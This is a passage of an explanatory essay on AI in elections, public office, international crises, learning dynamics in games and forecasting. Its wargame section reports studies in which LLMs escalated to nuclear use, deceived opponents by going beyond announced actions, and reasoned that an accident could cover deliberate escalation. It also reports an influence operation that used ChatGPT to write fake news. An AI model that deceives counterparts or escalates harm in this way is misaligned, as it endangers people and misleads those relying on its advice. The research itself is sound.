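Chatbots also have trouble recognising fakes. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that they consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes these tests and an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Some legitimate outlets published the stories, but it is unknown how many voters they influenced.

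### When both sides use it

Persuasion is strategic because its value to one campaign depends on what the other does. Suppose a chatbot operation costs $1 million and adds two percentage points to a campaign's lead, and each campaign values a point of lead at $1 million. If only one side buys it, that side is $1 million better off and its opponent is $2 million worse off. If both buy it, the effects cancel and each has wasted $1 million. Buying is still the better choice whatever the opponent does, just as delegating output decisions was for the firms. But if one side can afford twice as many conversations as the other, and the effect grows in proportion, it gains a net two points.

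There is little evidence that the effects of opposing persuaders cancel out, because the experiments gave each participant only one persuader at a time. The American results suggest that they might not cancel exactly, since the chatbot for Harris moved her opponents further than the chatbot for Trump moved his.

Some AI-made advertisements probably replaced filmed ones, so the jump in spending on them doesn't show that AI made campaigns more expensive. International Business Times UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) quotes an estimate by the advertising maker Fred Davis that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs $200,000 to generate.

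The evidence is mixed on whether the richer side gains. Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much computing in training made an LLM about 1.6 points more persuasive, which favours whoever can get the largest models. But they also had a small, freely available model generate at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Money may therefore matter more for reaching voters than for obtaining a model. If both campaigns rent the same models, the suppliers gain influence, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

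Campaigns have begun to adapt to AI. James Talarico, a Democrat who won his Senate race in Texas, was the target of several AI-made videos and ended his own advertisements with "Made by humans, not A.I." Others try to influence the chatbots that voters consult. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a left-wing group's platform that tracks what LLMs write about candidates and recommends ways to change it. It also describes similar research on the right into which sources the models cite.

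### Software that drafts a compromise

In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* in *Science*. Their system works with small groups. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement by reasoning together as equals.

1. Each member writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
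2. An LLM drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's written opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The members criticise the winning draft, and the LLM uses their criticisms to write new ones.
5. The system ranks the new drafts in the same way, and the members judge the result.

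The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

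A 56 per cent preference is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Sammy McKinney, who studies deliberative democracy at Cambridge, objected that people who only exchange text with a machine can't come to understand each other by explaining their feelings. Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, worried that a minority might be too small to affect the statement but suffer most from the decision. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on something false.

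People might also try to manipulate the Habermas Machine once something depends on the result. Suppose five residents want speed limits of 20, 20, 30, 30 and 40 miles an hour. If a mediator takes the average, the limit is 28, and the resident who wants 40 can raise it to 32 by claiming to want 60. If the mediator takes the middle value, the limit stays at 30 however much she exaggerates. The Habermas Machine's voting rule gives some similar protection, but an exaggerated opinion could still change the drafts and the predicted rankings. Participants in the experiments had little reason to exaggerate, because no law or budget depended on their answers.

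Public bodies have used simpler tools. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them through Polis, an online discussion platform. Software from Jigsaw, another part of Google, used an LLM to sort and summarise the ideas and show where residents agreed. It didn't draft a compromise, and it left local officials to decide what to do next.

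### Albania's AI minister

The clearest claim that a machine holds public office comes from Albania. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it minister of state for artificial intelligence and announced that it would take over the awarding of government contracts to remove corruption.

A year later, it had not done so. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been written. People therefore still award and sign the contracts. Diella has no staff, building or budget. The decree that appointed the government made Rama responsible for setting Diella up and running it, but nobody named anyone legally responsible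 for its decisions. The opposition has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, for allegedly rigging tenders in return for bribes. They have charged its director, who is under house arrest. There is no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme.

In September 2026 Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Diella would make public services easier to use and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). He has also announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he promised anyone with doubts could check its work by hand, and predicted that losing bidders would at first want to read every page.

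### A law drafted by ChatGPT

A less publicised case went further, because text written by software became law. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the draft unchanged, without telling the other 35 councillors where it came from. They passed it unanimously and the mayor signed it. Rosário then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent, but later said it was likely to become a trend.

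The process was legally normal. Rosário proposed a text, the council voted for it and the mayor signed it, so the decision was at step 2. But the draft contained terms that Rosário hadn't asked for, including a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter.

The Bulgarian report *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект* quotes Rama as saying that Albania has also begun a trial of AI in the administration's legal departments and will later extend it to every level.

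### Is legitimacy the limit?

One argument holds that machines will stay out of public office however capable they become, because they lack legitimacy, an accepted right to decide. A public decision places burdens on people who opposed it. They have reason to accept the decision if they can find out who made it, demand an explanation, appeal, and help to vote that person out at the next election. Software can supply an explanation, but it has no office or reputation to lose. A better model would make better decisions, but the people who opposed them would be no more willing to accept them.

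One objection is that voters don't elect most judges or central bankers either. Their authority comes from a law that sets their powers and allows appeals or oversight. A parliament could give a procurement program the same kind of authority, with published criteria, a right of appeal and a named official who answers for mistakes. That would be step 3, with software choosing suppliers within limits that people set. The official and the courts would keep final authority. So the argument may rule out giving a machine final authority without ruling out its use for thousands of routine decisions.

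Rama argues that legitimacy can depend on ability. Citizens who expect officials to take bribes might prefer a program that can't be bribed. The digital expert Ilir Kristaqi replied, in an interview quoted by ABC Color, that an AI is only as trustworthy as the people who manage it, and the investigation of AKSHI supports his point. Diella's case can't settle the dispute, because nobody has yet shown that it can choose suppliers well. Lack of ability may be limiting its role as much as lack of legitimacy.

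### Power without a transfer of authority

Machines can have power over public decisions even if they are kept out of office. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions, and the earlier distinction between formal and real authority gives part of the answer. The councillors in Porto Alegre had all the formal authority, but the 30-day deadline came from ChatGPT.

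An adviser can be powerful even without writing a word of the law. Take three councillors who must choose one project.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Road |
| Bruno | Library | Road | Park |
| Carla | Road | Park | Library |

Two of the three councillors prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the road, and two prefer the road to the park. If the council first votes between the library and the road, the library wins that vote and then loses to the park. If it starts with the road and the park, the library wins overall, and if it starts with the park and the library, the road does. Software that only suggests the order of the votes could therefore determine the result, as long as the councillors vote for what they prefer each time and don't question the order.

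Human clerks and advisers have always had this kind of influence. But a clerk works for one council, while a single LLM can advise hundreds, and its supplier can change the default suggestions for all of them with one update. If each council records only who voted and who signed, nobody will be able to trace the change.

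## Crises between states

In an international crisis, political leaders decide whether to threaten, attack or compromise, with advice from officials and military officers. Armed forces already use AI for some of this advice (step 2 on the scale of delegation), but no nuclear-armed government says it lets software make the decision.

### Why states fight when both would lose

War damages both sides, so both could gain by agreeing in advance to roughly the division that fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of taking all of it, and each side suffers damage worth 10. On average, A would get 60 − 10 = 50 and B would get 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both.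 The width of this range, 20, equals the total damage from the war.

Private information can still prevent a settlement. Suppose B may have a secret weapon, and A thinks the chance is 50 per cent. A would win a war 80 per cent of the time if B doesn't have the weapon and 40 per cent if it does. B would accept a demand for 50 in either case, but would accept a demand for 90 only if it had no weapon. Demanding 90 gives A 90 half the time and a war worth 40 − 10 = 30 the other half, an average of 60. That is more than 50, so A demands 90, and there is a war if B has the weapon. B can't prevent the war by saying it has the weapon, because it would say the same if it were bluffing. It could prove it by showing the weapon, but that might help A find a defence.

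The other main obstacle to a peaceful settlement is that nobody can enforce the states' promises. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and A's losses from a war would equal 10. B is growing stronger, so A's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 30 per cent in five years. B could then demand a new settlement that left A with as little as 20, and it can't convincingly promise now not to. If nearly all of the territory's value comes after those five years, A does better to fight now, for an average of 50 after losses.

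Some disputes concern things that the parties can't divide, such as a holy city. The two countries could draw lots for it, with a 60 per cent chance for A, and avoid the losses of a war. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 30 from fighting. Powell (2006) therefore treats indivisible stakes as another problem of commitment.

Fearon's theory explains what can block a settlement, but it is much less useful for explaining why a particular war broke out. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) compares that task to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

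### What learned systems could change

If both sides accepted the same accurate forecast of a war, they would be more likely to settle. Clifton imagines a war simulator that both trust. But an accurate simulator would need both sides' military secrets, so each government is more likely to build its own. In the example, no settlement is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120 per cent. If A's software puts A's chance at 75 per cent and B's software puts B's at 50 per cent, A will want at least 65 and B at least 40.

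A better estimate can even cause a war. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B has the secret weapon. Demanding 90 would get A only 45 on average, so it demands 50 and there is peace. A then acquires intelligence software whose reports on whether B has the weapon are right 80 per cent of the time. When the software reports no weapon, the chance that B has none rises from 25 to 57 per cent, so A demands 90. In 15 per cent of all cases, B has the weapon but the software reports that it doesn't, and A's demand leads to war. There would be no war if the software were always right.

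Learned systems could also help governments check that others are keeping their promises, for example by searching satellite images for missile sites that a treaty forbids. Limits on AI itself are harder to check than limits on missile silos, because a government can copy a model onto another computer without leaving anything visible from above. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) lists the difficulty of checking limits on AI among those facing any international agreement.

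Software might make commitments more credible. Clifton describes a game, devised by Moshe Tennenholtz, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither player gains by switching to a different program. To use this approach, governments would also have to prove that the published program controlled their weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz reported in 2025 that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may also be more believable, because people have less control over them. A government could therefore gain an advantage by giving up the chance to change its mind.

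AI could give leaders more time to respond by detecting an attack earlier, or less time by speeding up the attack. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says AI brings better warning and faster decisions, but also creates new vulnerabilities and could lead to unintended nuclear escalation. An exchange can pause trading when automated selling gets out of control, but no comparable authority can halt a war between two nuclear powers.

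The range of acceptable settlements also depends on the cost of war. If machines replaced many soldiers and cut each side's cost from 10 to 5, the range would shrink from 20 to 10.

The hopeful argument depends mostly on governments cooperating by sharing data, publishing code or admitting inspectors. But a government can buy faster weapons and secret forecasting software on its own, so the harmful changes may come first.

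### Crises played by language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of five LLMs in a simulated world of eight invented nations. In each of three starting situations, the nations chose from 27 kinds of action, from diplomacy to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases arms races ended in nuclear use.

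In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The LLMs agreed with the experts on many points but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected the LLMs' choices. Players had no nuclear options, so the comparison doesn't show whether experts would be slower than LLMs to use nuclear weapons.

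In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three newer models in charge of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table counts wins only in games against other models, but its other figures include both sides of the games a model played against itself.

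| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Times it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. When one side took a nuclear step, including making a threat, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

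The models also misled each other, as Cicero did in the board game Diplomacy. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels it went further than it had announced more than half the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. Payne warns that a model that looks safe in one test may be dangerous in another. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

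*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers varied by country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

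Part of the gap between this figure and Payne's 95 per cent comes from how the two studies count. His games lasted about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If every decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, nearly half the games would include one. The remaining difference must come from the models, the scenarios and the rules.

### Sensitivity to wording

Jensen and colleagues asked models each question about escalation five times, and all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation.

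The country being advised affected the models' answers more than added pressure did. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. To add pressure, some prompts included sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. These sentences increased DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points and GPT's by 4.2, but had no significant effect on most models. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

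A language model's sensitivity to instructions can also be useful. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reran an earlier wargame with two simple changes that required no retraining, and escalation fell substantially. But such safeguards depend on how staff set up the model, so they can fail if someone sets it up differently.

### Do the simulations exaggerate the danger?

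An LLM in a simulated crisis may recognise that it is playing a game and choose what would make sense in a game or a story. Human players also know they are in a game, so comparing LLMs with them helps account for this, especially if both receive the same briefings and options, as in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026). Simulations may still indicate how an LLM would advise a government in a real crisis, because it would receive a similar written briefing and might not be able to tell that the crisis was real.

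A more serious problem is that the rules can encourage escalation. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession could hardly ever help a player win, so it is less surprising that no model made one. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, four of the five options were threats or uses of force. All eight models chose a nuclear option less often than the 40 per cent expected from random answers. When the researchers allowed "None of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation, often to combine options or attach conditions.

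Payne, like Jensen and colleagues, is concerned about LLMs advising on nuclear war, and acknowledges that nobody proposes to let them decide on it. An officer might use an LLM to draft the options that a president sees, even if the president never asks one whether to attack. If nuclear threats regularly appear among those options, leaders may come to regard them as normal. None of these studies tested whether an LLM's advice changes what real commanders do.

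### What AI does in military command

Official documents describe software that sorts information and supports planning. In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, for its operations command. NATO said the system would help combine intelligence, identify targets, plan operations and speed up decisions. In December 2025 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial LLMs for tasks such as research, writing and analysing images. *The Washington Post* reported in March 2026 that Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran, but this was not an official account.

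A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't specify a level, and it applies to weapons rather than to every program that summarises evidence for a commander. It also doesn't report how often officers accept the software's suggestions, which matters because an officer who approves targets without checking them has in effect delegated the decision.

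### Who controls nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The table, based on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026), lists no such promise from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Statement | What people will control |
|---|---|---|
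| United States | Report to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | Human judgement has a "decisive role", under the country's top leaders |
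| China | Joint affirmation with the United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Decisions on nuclear use; it urges all nuclear states to promise this |

Congress has also made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This policy is narrower than the government's promise because it does not cover the information the president uses to decide.

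The accuracy of a warning system matters even if the president alone can order an attack. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, while real attacks happen on one day in a million. About 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. A president with five minutes to decide and no other evidence would be in control but could easily make a terrible mistake.

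The governments also don't agree on what their promises mean. The Arms Control Association reports that they have not agreed on definitions or limits for using AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not in active talks on enforcing human control. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define it.

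### The American and Chinese incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced regular talks with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The announcements match closely, except that the Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call them the "AI Dialogue". Both governments expected the next meeting by the end of November.

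The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the United States and China were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

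Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the US or China might send an alert if an autonomous agent broke into computer systems in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

A channel can carry a message within minutes, but the other side still has to believe it. A government whose AI agent had accidentally shut down a foreign power grid would want to say it was an accident, and so would a government that had ordered the attack. In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and Claude sometimes reasoned that an accident could provide cover for deliberate escalation. The agent's records would make an explanation more convincing, but they might reveal how the country's most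 advanced systems work. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects such information.

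## Whether outcomes become easier or harder to predict

Some theorists expect machines to make strategic outcomes easier to predict. Machines calculate better than people and hold no grudges, so they may behave more like the rational players of game theory. Anyone who can work out the Nash equilibrium could then forecast the result. Others expect that machines learning from one another will never settle on stable strategies, because each keeps adjusting to opponents that are also adjusting. Both can happen, depending on the game and how the machines learn.

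### Two programs play matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players, the matcher and the mismatcher, each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if their choices are the same and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each plays heads half the time.

Suppose both players are programs that learn by multiplicative weights, a standard method related to the regret matching used in poker. After each round, each program multiplies the probability of each of its actions by e^(η*u*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *u* is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current probabilities, and the step size η sets how fast the program learns.

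Let η be 1, and let the matcher start by playing heads with probability 0.6 and the mismatcher with probability 0.5. The matcher would have earned 0 on average from either choice, so it stays at 0.6. The mismatcher would have lost 0.2 with heads and gained 0.2 with tails, so its new probability of heads is

0.5e^(−0.2) / (0.5e^(−0.2) + 0.5e^(0.2)) = 0.401.

| Round | Matcher's probability of heads | Mismatcher's probability of heads |
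|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.401 |
| 3 | 0.503 | 0.310 |
| 5 | 0.180 | 0.476 |
| 7 | 0.366 | 0.926 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.552 |
| 13 | 0.803 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.969 |

The mismatcher moves towards tails, the matcher follows, and the mismatcher then has a reason to go back to heads. Each overshoots, so the swings grow. At equilibrium, both programs play heads and tails with probability one half each. Near that point, their distance from it grows by a factor of about √2 per round, so programs that started 0.001 away would be about 0.1 away after 13 or 14 rounds.

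*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proves that this kind of learning is chaotic: tiny differences in the starting point grow until nobody can usefully forecast day-to-day play. The result also holds for a family of related methods, when players use different methods from each other, and when step sizes slowly shrink. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends the result for multiplicative weights to almost all two-player zero-sum games, although its main theorem doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors. If players learned in infinitely small steps, the swings would continue but stop growing. According to *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023), play would then circle an equilibrium of this kind at a constant distance.

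The averages are easier to predict. Over the first 20 rounds, the matcher plays heads with an average probability of 0.43 and the mismatcher with 0.42, and in the long run both averages approach one half. This helps in forecasting how often heads will come up in a year, but not in betting on the next round.

### What learning can and cannot guarantee

A firm usually knows its own profits but not its rivals', and this limits what learning can achieve. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell studied rules by which each player adjusts its behaviour using only its own payoffs and what everyone is currently doing. They proved that no rule of this kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Many such rules do settle in particular games, and adding memory and random experimentation can help.

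To find out how common unsettled play is, Galla and Farmer (2013) simulated pairs of players who each had dozens of possible moves, with payoffs drawn at random, and varied how quickly the players forgot old results. Play settled when they forgot quickly. When they had long memories, play often cycled or became chaotic if their interests were opposed, and settled at any one of many possible points if their interests were shared. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) also finds that memory loss can prevent chaos, in games where people choose between routes that get slower as more people use them. A program that keeps all its past results may therefore be harder to predict than one that discards old ones. But real markets don't have random payoffs, so Galla and Farmer's simulations can't show how often real prices would be chaotic.

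A weaker guarantee applies to programs whose average regret falls to zero. Outside two-player zero-sum games such as two-player poker, their average play may not approach a Nash equilibrium. However, the frequency of each combination of moves approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have done better by always taking the same action.

Many patterns can meet this condition. In the territorial dispute between two countries, a country that mobilises alone gets 4 and the other gets 1. Both get 3 if neither mobilises and 0 if both do. If they take turns to mobilise, each averages 2.5. This meets the condition because a country that always or never mobilised, while the other kept to its turns, would have averaged only 2. A pattern in which the same country mobilises every time and the other holds back also meets it. A forecaster who knows only that neither country has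 any regret therefore can't tell which will get the land.

### Agents that work out the other side's strategy

Multiplicative weights responds only to the opponent's past actions. An LLM might instead use those actions to infer the opponent's strategy. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that agents that do this will eventually play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

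Each agent in the proof starts with a list of strategies its opponent might be using and a probability for each. After every round, it uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities in light of the new evidence. It then draws one strategy at random according to the probabilities and plays the best response to it. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the probability goes to the opponent's true strategy, or to others that call for the same response, so the random draw has almost no effect on what the agent plays.

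The proof depends on several assumptions:

- every agent sees all past moves;
- the opponent's real strategy is on the agent's list from the start;
- play eventually reveals that strategy, or at least how best to respond to it;
- all the agents reason in this way and carry out the plans they choose;
- the game isn't one in which every player would earn less by openly committing to a single action than it could guarantee by choosing at random.

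The last assumption rules out matching pennies, where a player who announces heads gets −1 but could guarantee an average of 0 by choosing at random. So Kang's theorem doesn't contradict the proofs of chaos. The two coffee shops' pricing game meets the assumption, because a shop that commits to £7 earns 40, the most it can guarantee.

Kang tested the idea with two copies of a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five games, with 20 runs of at least 200 rounds for each. One version of the model chose its move directly. Another predicted the opponent's next move and responded to that. The third inferred the opponent's whole strategy and used a simulation to compare possible responses. By rounds 190 to 200, all three versions played moves consistent with some equilibrium in every game, except that the direct version failed completely in a game between a buyer and a seller who can secretly lower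 quality.

This test was lenient. In a game like the coffee shops', both charging £7 and both charging £8 would have counted as success, so customers couldn't predict the price just from knowing that the agents had passed. Kang therefore also tested whether the agents could keep up one particular cooperative pattern. The version that inferred whole strategies did so in at least 99.5 per cent of the late rounds, and the others never did. When agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results, the figures were 73 to 79 per cent for that version and at most 15 per cent for the others. But each agent's prompt described the pattern and included an instruction to expect it from the opponent. The experiment shows that a model with the right software around it can follow such a pattern, but not that two companies' agents would independently find the same one.

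Like *When Machines Meet Each Other*, other tests have found LLMs far from equilibrium. Kang cites several studies in which popular models followed brittle rules of thumb, or changed their behaviour after small changes in wording. Kang also cites a study in which models' decisions didn't fit the probabilities they had stated, which is a problem for a theory in which agents act on their beliefs.

These findings are compatible with the theorem, because it describes what happens eventually without limiting how long that takes. A one-off negotiation gives an agent no history to learn from. Even over a long series of dealings, a firm may replace its model every few months, and its rivals must then start working out the new strategy.

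### Markets that settle

If no learning method settles in every game, a regulator might ask which markets do settle. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) brings together methods for answering this. One is to look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the programs learn and is lowest at the equilibrium, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding one for a market and its learning programs shows that play will approach the equilibrium.

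The output game from the discussion of delegation shows how this works. Two firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, firm 1's profit is (90 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁, and both produce 30 in equilibrium. Suppose each firm's program uses gradient ascent, changing its output in proportion to how much profit a small increase would add. For firm 1 the change is η(90 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂), where η is the learning rate. If both start at 20 with η = 0.1, they move to 23, then 25.1, and the gap to 30 shrinks by 30 per cent each time. With η = 0.7 they move to 41, then 17.9, then 43.3, and the swings keep growing. The firms, costs and customers are the same in both cases, so nobody could certify this market as stable without knowing how fast the programs learn.

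Some kinds of game are known to favour stability. In a potential game, such as the output game, whenever one player changes strategy to get a higher payoff, a single function shared by all the players also rises. Learning also tends to settle in games with strategic complements, which usually include price competition. Auctions are harder to analyse because a tiny change in a bid can turn a loss into a win.

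A certificate of this kind applies only to the learning method the analyst assumed. The Q-learning programs in the simulated shops could remember past prices, and their prices settled well above the competitive level, which simpler methods might have reached in the same market.

### AI systems in forecasting contests

Machines can also forecast what people will do. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, compares AI bots with its Pros, human forecasters chosen for their strong records. Both give probabilities for future events, such as whether a company will file to sell shares by a certain date. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the Pros' probability. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60 per cent and the Pros 70 per cent, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15.

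The first four rows of the table come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, and the last from Metaculus's analysis of its spring tournament. The scores compare a team of the best bots with a team of Pros.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
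| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means assigning the actual outcome about four fifths of the probability that the Pros did, and −1.3 means assigning it almost 99 per cent of that probability. The 2026 result is based on 99 questions and is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Nine of the ten individual Pros still finished ahead of every bot.

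The seasonal Metaculus Cup is open to a much wider field. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup had hundreds of entrants, who earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest. The previous three Cups had ranked bots against 551, 539 and 1,130 forecasters, and Metaculus's own bots had come 37th, 23rd and 33rd. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours on it, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

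The winner among hundreds of entrants usually needs luck as well as skill, though luck is a weaker explanation when three AI systems finish in the top five. The best human forecasters don't necessarily enter, and the questions look only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens such victories to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has little reason to understate their abilities.

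A third comparison had a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

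Strategic decisions need conditional forecasts, which are harder to make. A shopkeeper deciding whether to cut her price wants to know whether her rival would then cut his. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best human forecasters.

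Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead her. Her rival may have cut his price in most of the weeks when she cut hers, because both were short of customers. In a busy week, he might not follow her. She needs to know what her own cut would cause. Forecasting contests about oil prices or elections don't test that, because the outcomes don't depend on what the contestants predict.

### Forecasts that change the event

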